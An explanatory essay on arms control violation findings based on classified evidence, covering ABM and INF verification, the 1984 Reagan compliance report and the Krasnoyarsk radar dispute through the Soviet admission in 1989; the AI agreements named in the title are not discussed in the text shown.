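# Accusing a state of breaking an arms control treaty on secret evidence: from the Krasnoyarsk radar to the INF Treaty, and what it implies for AI agreements

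## Who decides that an arms control treaty was broken, and why is the evidence secret?

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit or give up some kind of weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several during the Cold War, including the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 and the INF Treaty in August 2019. Washington accused Moscow of breaking both, and both times it kept most of its evidence classified.

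When a government formally accuses another state of breaking an arms control treaty, it issues a violation finding. The finding is unilateral, although the word sounds judicial. The government makes it on its own authority, without a decision by a court, an inspectorate or a joint commission. The accused state can reject the finding, and no higher authority can settle the dispute.

### Watching without a referee

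The 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) covers verification in two short articles. Article XII requires each side to use its national technical means, which are its own satellites, seismic stations, signal interception and other remote sensing. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment.

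Two governments that constantly spied on each other agreed, in a binding treaty, not to interfere with some of that spying. But neither promised to show the other what it had collected, and much of the secrecy in later disputes comes from that omission.

National technical means also have gaps. *Soviet Radar Site* (Los Angeles Times, March 1985) reported that American satellites could detect an object four inches across and identify one four feet across. Cloud and the long Arctic night could still obscure their view. A cruise missile built to fly 300 miles also looks the same from above as one built to fly 3,000, which is a serious problem under a treaty that bans missiles by range. To judge range, an analyst needs to observe a flight test and would also like to have the telemetry (the radio signals that a test missile sends back to its engineers), but Moscow had begun encoding those signals.

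The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) repeated the article on national technical means and added inspectors. Each side could make 20 inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then ten a year for five more. It could also station inspectors permanently at the gates of one missile plant. The yearly inspections covered only bases and support facilities on an agreed list, and a government hiding a banned missile would keep it somewhere else. These inspections ended in 2001 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation), after which the parties again relied on satellites and interception.

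Each treaty had a committee for raising doubts about compliance. The ABM Treaty's was the Standing Consultative Commission, which also handled the SALT agreements, the 1970s accords on long-range missiles and bombers. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers of its choice, and the two teams met in Geneva at least twice a year. Under the treaty, they could discuss questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", but could exchange information only "on a voluntary basis". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the commission could not impose sanctions. Because each country had one commissioner, the accused state could not be outvoted.

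The INF Treaty's counterpart, the Special Verification Commission, met whenever either side asked and had no more power. When the United States convened it in 2016 over a Russian missile, both sides aired their complaints and made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

The regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission barred either side from publishing the commission's proceedings unless both commissioners expressly agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, defended this rule to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a secret hearing, which the committee published six weeks later, with parts deleted, as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said privacy had made the exchanges candid and so had helped to solve problems. He granted that it went against the American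 preference for openness, but said the executive told the relevant committees of Congress about any understandings reached.

The Carter administration thought the commission's private talks worked. In 1979 it told the Senate that, for each activity the Americans had raised, either the Soviets had stopped or later information had settled the concern. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, thought Carter's people had resolved their concerns by accepting the violations. He told the Los Angeles Times that the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities, when "the problem is violations". The disagreement is about Soviet motives. Quiet talks between technicians are the best way to resolve a suspicious act that comes from misreading the treaty, but if Moscow has decided to cheat, they give it more time to do so.

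### How Washington reaches a finding

The American procedure has kept nearly the same order of steps even as its committees have changed. Intelligence agencies work out what the other side did. Policy officials and lawyers compare that with the text of the obligation. The president, or the State Department on the president's behalf, then reports the conclusion to Congress in public and classified versions.

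In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Coats told reporters in 2018 that compliance determinations are "ultimately made by the interagency US policy community", while intelligence agencies analyse activities that bear on a country's obligations. So an official who says that "intelligence shows" a violation is combining two claims. Intelligence may show that a missile flew a certain distance from a certain launcher, but policy officials make the legal and political judgement that the flight broke a treaty.

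The same order held in the 1970s. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reports that, by the State Department's account at the time, an intelligence steering group and a policy working group under the National Security Council studied the data, and the working group sent its recommendations to the president. Buchheim told the senators that a top secret file traced each question the United States raised, from the intelligence finding that something questionable had happened or might have happened, through the study inside the government, to the talks in Geneva.

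The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* now requires the president to send Congress a compliance report by 15 April each year. The secretary of state prepares it in consultation with the secretaries of defence and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Director of National Intelligence must agree to the report. Under another provision of the U.S. Code, the defence secretary can trigger an interagency review of a suspected significant breach that the latest report left out.

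Congress has not always respected the line that Coats drew. A 2017 law required the Director of National Intelligence to notify Congress, within 15 days, of any Russian system that the director "determines is inconsistent with the INF Treaty". That determination is very nearly a legal conclusion, yet the law assigns it to an intelligence officer. If the president misses the April deadline, the director must also send Congress an assessment of other countries' compliance by 15 June. The boundary between fact and law is therefore less clear in practice than in the official description, but it is still the right one to look for in any particular finding.

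The statute requires the report to be unclassified, with classified annexes "as appropriate", and to summarise in detail the intelligence behind each suspected breach, at least in those annexes. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) notes that some findings, as well as the evidence for them, may appear only in annexes marked Secret or Top Secret, so the public cannot know how many accusations there are.

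Mostly members of six congressional committees can check the evidence, which provides real but purely domestic oversight. Neither the accused state nor US allies have a right to see the annexes. The report also covers the accuser's own conduct, and the 2025 edition found the United States in compliance with all its obligations.

### The questions inside a finding

A finding that a state broke a treaty contains up to four claims: what the treaty forbids, what the accused state did, whether it did so deliberately, and how serious the violation is.

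Treaties are public, so outsiders can usually argue about the text as well as officials can, although some agreed interpretations were kept in the commission's private papers. The ABM Treaty required any new radar for early warning of missile attack to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, but it allowed a large radar anywhere if its purpose was to track objects in space. Anyone who read the treaty could see that the legality of a large radar in the middle of Siberia, such as the one at Krasnoyarsk, depended on its purpose.

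A facility's purpose is a question of fact, and the evidence for it comes from satellites, intercepts and informants. Under some agreements, intent matters as well. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Since nobody can predict the yield of a new weapon exactly, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Whether a Soviet test slightly over the limit was a violation therefore depended on the yield its designers had expected. A seismometer cannot measure that expectation, so the best evidence would be a design document or someone who had been present when the designers discussed the test.

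The seriousness of a violation is again open to debate. By March 1985 the Reagan administration had charged Moscow, with varying certainty, with 14 violations, yet Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that American security had "not yet suffered" from them. He could say so without declassifying anything, and a critic could dispute it using general military knowledge.

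Secrecy therefore makes it hardest to judge what happened and whether it was deliberate. A reader who has only the public version can follow the legal argument and form a view of the stakes, but must take the rest on trust.

### What the secrecy protects

Officials usually say they withhold evidence to protect "sources and methods", meaning the people, devices and techniques that yield intelligence. A published photograph reveals how sharp the camera is. A quoted conversation reveals which line is tapped or, if only five people heard the remark, narrows the search for an informant. The accused state then changes its cipher, moves the test indoors or makes an arrest, and the accuser has less evidence the next time.

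In 1927 Britain lost an intelligence source by using it publicly to show that the Soviet Union had broken an agreement. Under a 1921 trade agreement, the Soviet government had promised to refrain from hostile propaganda against the British Empire. In May 1927 police looking for proof of a breach raided the offices of the Soviet trade company in London but found little of use, so the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read deciphered Soviet telegrams aloud in the House of Commons. The telegrams were excellent evidence, but reading them out revealed that Britain had broken the Soviet diplomatic cipher. The Soviets changed to one-time pads, which nobody can break if users follow the rules, and for years afterwards British codebreakers could read almost none of Moscow's high-grade diplomatic traffic.

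American officials have suspected accused states of trying to draw out this sort of slip. Coats said that Russia, when confronted over its missile, kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. He may well be right, but an innocent government would ask for the same details, so the demand is weak evidence of either guilt or innocence.

Governments also withhold evidence for reasons other than protecting sources and methods. The commission's privacy rule kept the exchanges in Geneva out of print. In a secret directive of early 1987, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan explained that the public report left out any issue the United States had not yet raised with Moscow. The classified report covered everything, and officials would use it to brief Congress and the allies.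 An outsider cannot tell whether something was left out to protect a valuable agent, because talks were unfinished or because the evidence was weak.

### Material breach and the lawful replies

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules for treaties, a party to a two-party treaty may invoke the other's violation as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty, in whole or in part, only if the violation is a material breach. The article defines a material breach as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Because the test is how important the broken provision is, a late notification will rarely qualify, but a banned missile very well might.

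American law separates finding a treaty violation from deciding whether it is a material breach. The State Department declared in July 2014 that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, but that December Congress passed a law still requiring the president to assess whether the noncompliance amounted to a material breach.

A government that believes it has been wronged can take milder steps first. It can protest and ask for an explanation, or build up its own forces in ways the treaty allows. It can also take countermeasures, which means withholding something it owes the violator to get the violator to comply again. The United States took countermeasures in 2023 under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, after finding Russia in violation. According to the U.S. State Department, Washington stopped sending data updates and most notifications, blocked inspections on its territory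 and withheld missile telemetry, but kept to the treaty's limits on the weapons themselves. Washington cited customary law's requirements of prior notice, proportionality and reversibility.

A party can also leave a treaty by withdrawing, which does not require a violation. Both the ABM and the INF treaties let a party withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The party had to state what the events were, but it did not have to prove them to anyone.

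In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing SALT II, and gave Soviet noncompliance as the main reason. The Senate had never ratified the treaty, so American observance was a political commitment, and he could drop it without any of these procedures.

In all of these replies, the accuser acts on its own judgement and at its own risk. If its finding is wrong, its countermeasure is itself a breach. With no court to settle the matter, the parties can argue indefinitely over whether the countermeasure was justified.

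### The report of 23 January 1984

American findings still broadly follow a form that dates from the first Reagan administration. After concerns about Soviet compliance grew in 1982, Reagan set up a senior group to examine it. Many members of Congress were also worried, and in an authorisation act for fiscal year 1984 they required the president to report on whether the Soviet Union was complying with the arms control agreements it had joined. An interagency Arms Control Verification Committee, under Reagan's national security adviser, had followed the senior group about a year before that report.

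Reagan sent it on 23 January 1984 with a covering message and a public fact sheet, both now in the Reagan Library (1984). The fact sheet covers seven matters. For nearly all of them, it gives the agreement's legal status, the obligation, the issue officials examined and the finding, in that order. This layout is good because it separates the rule from the conduct and shows which commitments are legally binding and which are only political.

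| Matter | Agreement | Grade in the public text |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and toxin weapons | Biological Weapons Convention; Geneva Protocol of 1925 | "repeatedly violated" |
| Notice of the military exercise Zapad-81 | Helsinki Final Act (political commitment) | "violated" |
| Large radar near Krasnoyarsk | ABM Treaty | "almost certainly" a violation |
| Encoding of missile-test signals | SALT II (unratified) | "a violation" |
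| SS-X-25 missile | SALT II (unratified) | "probable violation" of the limit on new types; violation of a rule on warhead weight |
| SS-16 missile | SALT II (unratified) | "probable violation" |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (unratified) | "likely violation" |

The grades measure how certain a violation was, not how serious it was. Moscow's inadequate notice of a military exercise was graded "violated", while the radar, which concerned the core of the most important arms control treaty then in force, was graded "almost certainly". A newspaper reader who went by the strength of the language would have thought the inadequate notice was the more serious violation.

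The fact sheet also did not define its terms. It does not explain how "probably" differs from "likely", or how much evidence would justify a plain "violated". It says the government could not reach a definitive conclusion about the SS-16 or the nuclear tests, yet it calls the first a probable violation and the second a likely one. The U.S. State Department now uses "violation" only where the government has made a determination, and "compliance concern" where it has reason for suspicion but factual or legal doubt remains. By that standard, several of the 1984 charges would have been compliance concerns.

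The findings include very little evidence. The one on the radar is a single sentence stating that the installation's siting, orientation and capability are prohibited, with no photograph, bearing or estimate of power. The finding on nuclear tests refers to "a number of tests" without specifying which ones, how many or how far they exceeded the limit. The charge that toxins had been used as weapons names Laos, Kampuchea and Afghanistan but gives no date, sample or witness. Three of the seven findings describe their evidence as ambiguous.

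The fact sheet comes closest to demonstrating a violation in the case of the SS-X-25. Moscow maintained that this missile was a version of an old one and so did not count as the one new type it was allowed. According to the fact sheet, even if that were true, an old type with a single warhead had to carry a warhead weighing at least half of the missile's total payload, and this one fell short. A reader can follow this argument because it gives a rule and a threshold, but the fact sheet acknowledges that it rests on "the one test for which data are available" and does not include the data.

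Later editions of the report were far longer but still drew the complaint that they offered little evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made that complaint about the 2020 edition in its headline.

Congress asked for more after the first report, and for fiscal year 1985 it called for both classified and unclassified versions. Reagan sent them on 1 February 1985 with his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, in which he told the public that there were further compliance issues he would not disclose while they were under review. He also dropped the "almost certainly" from the earlier charge over the radar and said the Soviet Union had "violated" the ABM Treaty.

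## What showed that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty, and why did Moscow admit it?

In October 1989, less than five years after Reagan dropped "almost certainly" from his accusation, the Soviet foreign minister told his parliament that the Krasnoyarsk radar had broken the ABM Treaty. Internal papers from both governments have since become public, so outsiders can compare Washington's claims with its analysts' measurements, and Moscow's claims with what its officials believed.

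The radar stood at Abalakovo, near Yeniseysk and well north of the city of Krasnoyarsk, and the documents refer to it by all three names. It was a large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and so can track many objects at once without turning its antenna. American analysts first identified it in satellite pictures in July 1983, probably about two years after construction began.

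### The rule and its exceptions

In Article VI(b) of the treaty, each side promised not to deploy any new radar for early warning of a strategic missile attack except "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, two American arms control advisers, Nitze and Timbie, reminded Secretary of State George Shultz in September 1988 that the negotiators had cared about radars because large ones take longer to build than anything else a country needs to defend itself against missiles. If neither side could build them inland, each would have years of notice before the other could protect its whole territory.

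An agreed statement attached to the treaty allows large phased-array radars for five other uses, though. Reagan went through these uses in *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, which gave his delegates to a treaty review a case against the radar.

| Permitted use | Where the radar may stand | The radar near Krasnoyarsk |
|---|---|---|
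| Missile defence | Inside the one permitted defence area | Outside it |
| Missile defence testing | On an agreed test range | Not on one |
| Early warning | On the periphery, facing outward | Over 700 km inside the border, facing across Soviet territory |
| Tracking objects in space | Anywhere | Moscow's main explanation |
| Monitoring treaty compliance | Anywhere | Moscow claimed this too |

The first three rows can be settled with a map. The antenna faced roughly northeast, and the Soviet border in that direction was 4,600 km away, so the radar was not on the "periphery" or facing "outward" under any reasonable reading of those words. But the American charge still depended on the radar's purpose.

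### What the photographs could settle

A photograph can show where a building stands, which way it faces, how big it is, how steeply its face slopes and whether it looks like other buildings, but it cannot show what the building is for.

The National Photographic Interpretation Center studied satellite pictures for the American intelligence agencies. Its January 1984 report, *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR*, put the radar about 760 km from the nearest border, with its antenna facing 40 degrees east of north. That same month, Reagan gave the public one sentence about the radar.

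The analysts then compared the Krasnoyarsk radar with other Soviet radars. Its transmitting antenna was 45 metres long and 37 metres high, the same size as the one at Sary-Shagan in Kazakhstan. Its receiving antenna, 840 metres away, was 95 metres long, as were those at Sary-Shagan, Pechora and Lyaki. The analysts believed that all of these were early-warning radars.

Both faces also sloped back by 20 degrees, which suits a radar that scans the horizon for approaching warheads. Older Soviet early-warning radars had the same slope and could follow a warhead from the horizon up to about 65 degrees. Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined faces at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the sky. The radars that managed Moscow's missile defences sloped at 25 degrees.

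The slope alone would not persuade a sceptic, since one of the four satellite-tracking faces has it too. The radar's resemblance to others that Moscow had already described as early-warning radars is much better evidence. The Krasnoyarsk radar also filled a gap in the Soviet early-warning network. Together, these two facts make it hard to believe that it was built for space tracking.

Reagan's delegates also argued that the radar would do the job Moscow claimed for it badly. They said it could not watch spacecraft from existing Soviet launch sites as they entered orbit or landed, or follow a satellite launched from Vandenberg, the American base in California, on its first orbit. It might occasionally detect some satellites in medium and high orbits, but other Soviet radars were better at this. The Soviets had suggested that the antenna's electronics would aim the beam at a different angle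 from its face. The Americans replied that the face still had the best slope for scanning the horizon.

The Soviet explanation was partly true. The Russian arms specialist Podvig (2002) writes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the radar would certainly have tracked objects in space as well. But it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and at Gabala in Azerbaijan, and he concludes that it should have counted as an early-warning radar.

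The radar's purpose was therefore an inference, but a strong one, and nearly all the evidence for it could be photographed. In 1984 Washington could have published the radar's distance from the border, the direction it faced and the comparison with the other radars at very little risk, because the Soviets already knew where they had put it. A map and a table of measurements would have made the argument nearly as well as a photograph.

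The public record does not make clear why the Reagan administration went from calling the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 to calling it a violation outright in February 1985. Imagery analysts had already judged the radar's purpose by January 1984, and the unclassified 1985 report, now in the Reagan Library, gives the same grounds as the one before it. The most likely reason appears in the March 1987 compliance report, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, in which Reagan told Congress that continued construction and "the absence of credible alternative explanations" had reinforced the assessment. He also cited "conclusive evidence" of the radar's purpose, but did not give it in the public version.

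### Early warning or missile defence?

American officials made two charges about the radar, and people often confused them. The first was that it was an early-warning radar in a place the treaty forbade. The second, more alarming charge was that it was for battle management, which means tracking incoming warheads and directing interceptors at them, as part of a nationwide defence. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported as fact that the radar could do this for much of Soviet Asia.

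In 1988, twenty senators wrote to Reagan to make the case that the radar was for battle management. Powell, his national security adviser, attached their letter to a briefing paper, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. The senators wrote that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar that the United States had planned in 1969 for its own nationwide defence, and that it stood near many Soviet missile bases. They added that building it so far inland gave up at least six minutes of warning, which seemed strange for a warning radar.

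According to a press account, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, an official American report also used the six lost minutes of warning to rule out early warning as the radar's purpose. But the lost minutes are weak evidence, because a government that found the proper site too expensive or too difficult would have lost them too.

The CIA leaned towards the more mundane explanation, that the radar was for early warning. The full title of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) includes the words "Closing the Final Gap in Coverage". That November, Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director, said in a speech, *The Soviets and SDI*, that the new radar closed the last gap in the existing early-warning coverage and that it violated the treaty.

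The intelligence agencies disagreed about battle management, and some of the disagreement became public at the time. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported written answers from Gates to Senator William Proxmire. Gates said that some analysts thought such radars less suitable for battle management than others did, because they were huge and fixed, an enemy could attack them directly, and nuclear explosions might blind them. A defence that depended on a few such radars might not be worth having. His colleague Lawrence Gershwin told Congress that the radar could supply tracking data to a missile defence, but that this did not necessarily mean the Soviets intended to have one.

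The agencies were still divided in late 1988. *Report to the President on Responses to Soviet ABM Treaty Violations*, which the defence secretary, Carlucci, sent to the White House, includes a secret Pentagon paper setting out their positions. All of them agreed that the new Soviet radars had the technical potential to support a widespread missile defence, but they disagreed about whether the Soviets would ever deploy a defence that relied on those radars. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought all nine radars would be suitable, including the eight that were legal. The rest of the government had not agreed on a view, though newspaper readers could easily have missed this.

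The two charges were also hard to reconcile legally. Article VI(b) governs early-warning radars, while a radar built to direct interceptors falls under the treaty's separate limits on missile defence and would have been illegal even on the Soviet coast. An official who insisted that the radar could not be for early warning therefore weakened the Article VI(b) charge, which was simpler and was the one American evidence could prove.

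### Four hours inside

In September 1987 the Soviets let a group of Americans into the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* reports that they were the first Westerners there: three Democratic congressmen (Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody), four congressional staff members and two outside scientists. They spent four hours in the two main buildings, where they saw several floors of the receiver and two floors of the transmitter. They took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of videotape, and brought home concrete samples.

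The visitors were not impressed, and Downey said that an American inspector would have condemned the place. The radar was at least two years from completion, and they saw no reinforced walls or other protection against a nuclear blast. A radar would need such protection to keep directing interceptors during an attack. They concluded that it was unlikely ever to be usable for missile defence and that it did not violate the treaty "at this time".

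Charles Redman, the State Department's spokesman, called the visit a small but welcome step towards openness. He also said that it did not change the American finding, that only dismantlement would resolve the matter, and that the Soviets were looking for good publicity a week before a meeting of foreign ministers. In the next compliance report, in December 1987, Reagan pointed out that the radar's location and orientation were still inconsistent with the treaty.

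Redman and Reagan were right about the siting charge. Visitors could not learn from the fourth floor how far the building was from the border or which way it faced, and those facts mattered once one accepted that the radar was for early warning. The visit did produce some evidence about battle management that satellites had not supplied. The thin walls and cheap concrete made it a little less likely that the building was meant to survive the start of a nuclear war.

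The words "at this time" seem to rest on a different argument, that an unfinished radar is not yet deployed. This is a fair point about the text, which forbids each side "to deploy" such radars. But the rule was meant to give years of notice, which would be lost if a violation began only when the radar was switched on. The following summer, an official who favoured a tough line made the same objection in the Los Angeles Times article *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged*, asking whether 100 new missile silos would become illegal only once the missiles were inside.

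The visit did not change American opinion. In an editorial that month, *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, the Los Angeles Times still took the violation for granted and wondered about Moscow's motive, since two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job legally.

### What Moscow knew

Moscow chose the Krasnoyarsk site mainly to save money. According to Podvig, the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernise its early-warning network, and hoped to avoid trouble with the treaty by classing it as a space-surveillance radar. Two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, described the choice of site in a 1995 book, which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A legal site, such as Norilsk in the far north, had brutal weather and nothing to support a huge building project. After much internal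 argument, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff settled the matter in favour of Krasnoyarsk. "The economic rationale proved the determining factor", the two men wrote, and nobody foresaw the political damage.

This memoir fits what American intelligence had worked out on its own, which matters because memoirs can flatter their authors. In July 1988, seven years before the book came out, CIA director William Webster told Reagan that the Soviets probably needed to fill a gap in their warning coverage and could not put the radar on the edge of the country because "it's all wasteland up there".

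The best evidence from the Soviet side is a short internal note of 24 December 1986 by Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control in the Communist Party's central apparatus. George Washington University has published it in English. Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward, across Soviet territory, to cover a missile threat from the northeast. He added that Moscow had given the Americans numerous explanations about the control of space, which the Americans disputed.

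Katayev's note confirms that the antenna faced inland, which photographs had already established, and that the radar had the purpose the Americans had only inferred. He was not writing for foreigners, and he wrote the note ten months before the Soviets first promised to stop work. It therefore supports the public confession of 1989, which a sceptic could otherwise have dismissed as a concession made to get the new treaty Moscow wanted.

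Moscow nevertheless kept to the space-tracking story in public for almost two more years. At the treaty review of August 1988, the chief Soviet arms control official, Viktor Karpov, had lunch alone with William Burns, the head of the American delegation. By Burns's account, in an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, Karpov conceded that the radar was in the wrong place. He suggested adding baffles to narrow its beam and letting American inspectors check them. A few days later he suggested that the two countries might run the radar together to track objects in deep space, and he mentioned a Kremlin faction strongly opposed to destroying it. Burns rejected both proposals.

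On 1 September, eight days after that lunch, the USSR delegation's *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) said "once again" that the station was for tracking objects in space. It also said that the American claims rested on assumptions and subjective evaluations. The delegation offered to dismantle the radar's equipment if the United States would keep to the ABM Treaty as signed in 1972. This condition referred to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for defences in space, which his administration wanted to test under a looser reading of the treaty.

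The Soviets also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased-array ones. The Soviet delegation argued that neither place was on the edge of American territory and that Washington itself said Thule was for missile warning. The United States replied that both stations were older than the treaty, which restricts only radars deployed "in the future", and that modernising them was allowed.

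That defence is reasonable but has two weaknesses. The new radars were a different type from the old ones, and Fylingdales is in Yorkshire, which is hard to describe as on the periphery of the United States. In July 1988 General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried that the Soviets might take down their own radar and then press hard for the Americans to do the same at Thule and Fylingdales. But even a good case against Thule would not have justified Krasnoyarsk, because at most it would have shown that both sides had broken the same article.

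At the August review, the Soviets also unexpectedly complained about a new radar at Vardø in Norway. They said its signals resembled those of American missile-defence radars. White House staff had to find out what the radar was. Meanwhile, the State Department told the delegation to leave the matter out of its reports because it was sensitive.

### Washington looks for a reply

By then hardly anyone in American politics doubted the violation. In February 1987 the Senate had voted 93 to 2 to call the radar a clear violation and demand its dismantlement, and in May the House had voted 416 to 0 that its construction broke the treaty. Krepon recalls that prominent supporters of arms control agreed. Paul Warnke, who had run Carter's arms control agency, told Congress so at least twice. Robert McNamara, McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan and Gerard Smith, who had led the American team that negotiated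 the ABM Treaty, criticised Moscow in print. These people did not take Reagan's word on nuclear weapons, but they could judge the radar's position for themselves, and the Soviet explanation did not convince them.

In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists had taken a milder view, saying the radar appeared to be an isolated event that the two governments could resolve by negotiation. By the summer of 1988 they had been talking for five years, and the administration had to decide whether to declare a material breach.

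On 6 July, Reagan's senior advisers debated whether to declare the radar a material breach of the treaty, according to *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, in Foreign Relations of the United States. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, wanted the declaration. He argued that the radar violated a central part of the treaty and that no future president would act if Reagan did not. Burns wanted to use the threat of a declaration as leverage at the review. Webster gave no policy advice but said he thought the breach was material.

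The State Department opposed declaring a material breach. John Whitehead, the deputy secretary, said pressure was working because the Soviets had stopped building and might take the radar down as part of START, the treaty then being negotiated to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Max Kampelman, a senior arms negotiator, called material breach "magic words" that would signal an intention to withdraw from the ABM Treaty, which almost nobody in the room wanted to do. Herres, who described the radar as "this structure (which someday could house a radar)", said the Joint Chiefs could see no material breach until it began operating.

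Edwin Meese, the attorney general, compared the Soviets to a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again, and has still committed a crime. He told the meeting that this was not a political issue, because a breach was either material or it was not. When someone raised the opinion of the State Department's legal adviser, who thought the breach was not material while the radar was unfinished, Meese said the issue was political, not legal. A few minutes later he said that a material breach was "simply a matter of fact". Meese contradicted himself, but the category of material breach is also unclear. Every agency had the same intelligence about the radar but they still disagreed about whether the breach was material, so more disclosure would not have settled the argument.

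Within days someone leaked the split to the Los Angeles Times as a three-to-two agency vote for declaring a breach. Reagan did not follow the majority. *ABM Treaty Review*, by Heiser, Tobey and Linhard of his National Security Council staff, had pointed out that reporters would ask what had prompted the declaration and what the United States would do next. Nothing about the radar had changed, and the United States had no response ready. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs might even have to tell Congress that the unfinished radar was not a militarily significant violation.

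In *National Security Decision Directive 312* (Foreign Relations of the United States), Reagan chose to warn Moscow at the review that he would have to consider the declaration afterwards, and ordered the Pentagon to draw up a range of proportionate responses by 1 November.

The Pentagon came up with eleven options. It could keep one to three old missile submarines that were due to retire, develop better devices for getting warheads past defences, deploy 50 more Minuteman III missiles or keep its nuclear-armed B-52G bombers. Four other options would have sped up or deployed parts of a missile defence. The last three were policy measures, such as refusing to attend a session of the Standing Consultative Commission. The planners had already rejected keeping two other submarines for an extra year because both would run out of fuel in 1989.

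Carlucci, who had pressed for the declaration in July, sent the list on with little enthusiasm. Every option had drawbacks and limited military use. Those that would add to American nuclear forces offered marginal gains at a cost the budget could barely cover, and some might look out of proportion to a single radar. He thought the president had already taken "a most fitting political response" by telling Moscow that the United States would not conclude START, or any agreement on defence and space, until the Soviets dealt with the radar.

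Reagan never declared a material breach. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, he wrote in his diary that a decision on the radar had come up again. "We do not have time to change that to a 'Material Breach'", he added, according to an editorial note in Foreign Relations of the United States.

### Stopping work, giving way and owning up

Construction almost certainly stopped in October 1987. Reagan informed Congress that December that Gorbachev had told Shultz on 23 October that he was imposing a one-year moratorium. Webster gave the National Security Planning Group the same month, and the Los Angeles Times reported in July 1988 that the announcement came "last October". The newspaper's 1989 report on the Soviet admission, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, instead dated the halt to October 1988, when the moratorium was due to expire.

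It is less clear whether all work stopped on the day the moratorium began. In December 1987 the Americans could still see activity at the site, and because only interior work remained, they could not easily tell whether construction had stopped. The moratorium was real by July 1988, when the CIA saw no serious work and the Soviets had not even repaired damage from the previous year's weather.

Washington wanted much more than a halt to construction. Reagan's delegates had instructions to ask the Soviets to demolish both buildings and blow up their foundations, so that nobody could finish the radar quickly later. In September 1988 the two foreign ministers discussed dismantling the radar and perhaps using the site for something else. Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz that the antennas and the buildings that carried them had to be removed, though the power supply might stay. In December Gorbachev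 said the radar was being dismantled, but White House officials saw nothing new in his position.

The Soviets gave way in September 1989, when Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, met Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming. By Krepon's account, Shevardnadze told Baker that the Krasnoyarsk station was an early-warning radar, that the Soviets had put it there for convenience and to save money, and that they would dismantle it. On 23 October he told the Supreme Soviet that the station had been "an open violation of ABM" and that the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out.

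Soviet leaders spent four years on a question that Katayev had answered in a short note in 1986. Karpov's remark about a Kremlin faction suggests that they spent at least some of that time arguing about whether to give up an expensive radar, long after officials knew it broke the treaty.

American pressure explains much of the decision to dismantle the radar, but some kinds of pressure worked better than others. The threat to declare a material breach was weak because the Americans had no planned response to a breach and most of them did not want to leave the treaty. The July debate had leaked, so Moscow could read about this in the newspapers. The refusal to conclude START was stronger. It required no sacrifice from the Pentagon, lasted as long as the radar did, and withheld something that, as Krepon notes, Gorbachev wanted and needed.

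He was also giving up less than the radar's size suggests. Podvig calculates that the only American missiles able to exploit the gap in the northeast were on submarines in the Pacific and were not accurate enough for a disarming first strike. The Soviet Union could therefore manage without the radar, though it had broken an important treaty to build it for less money.

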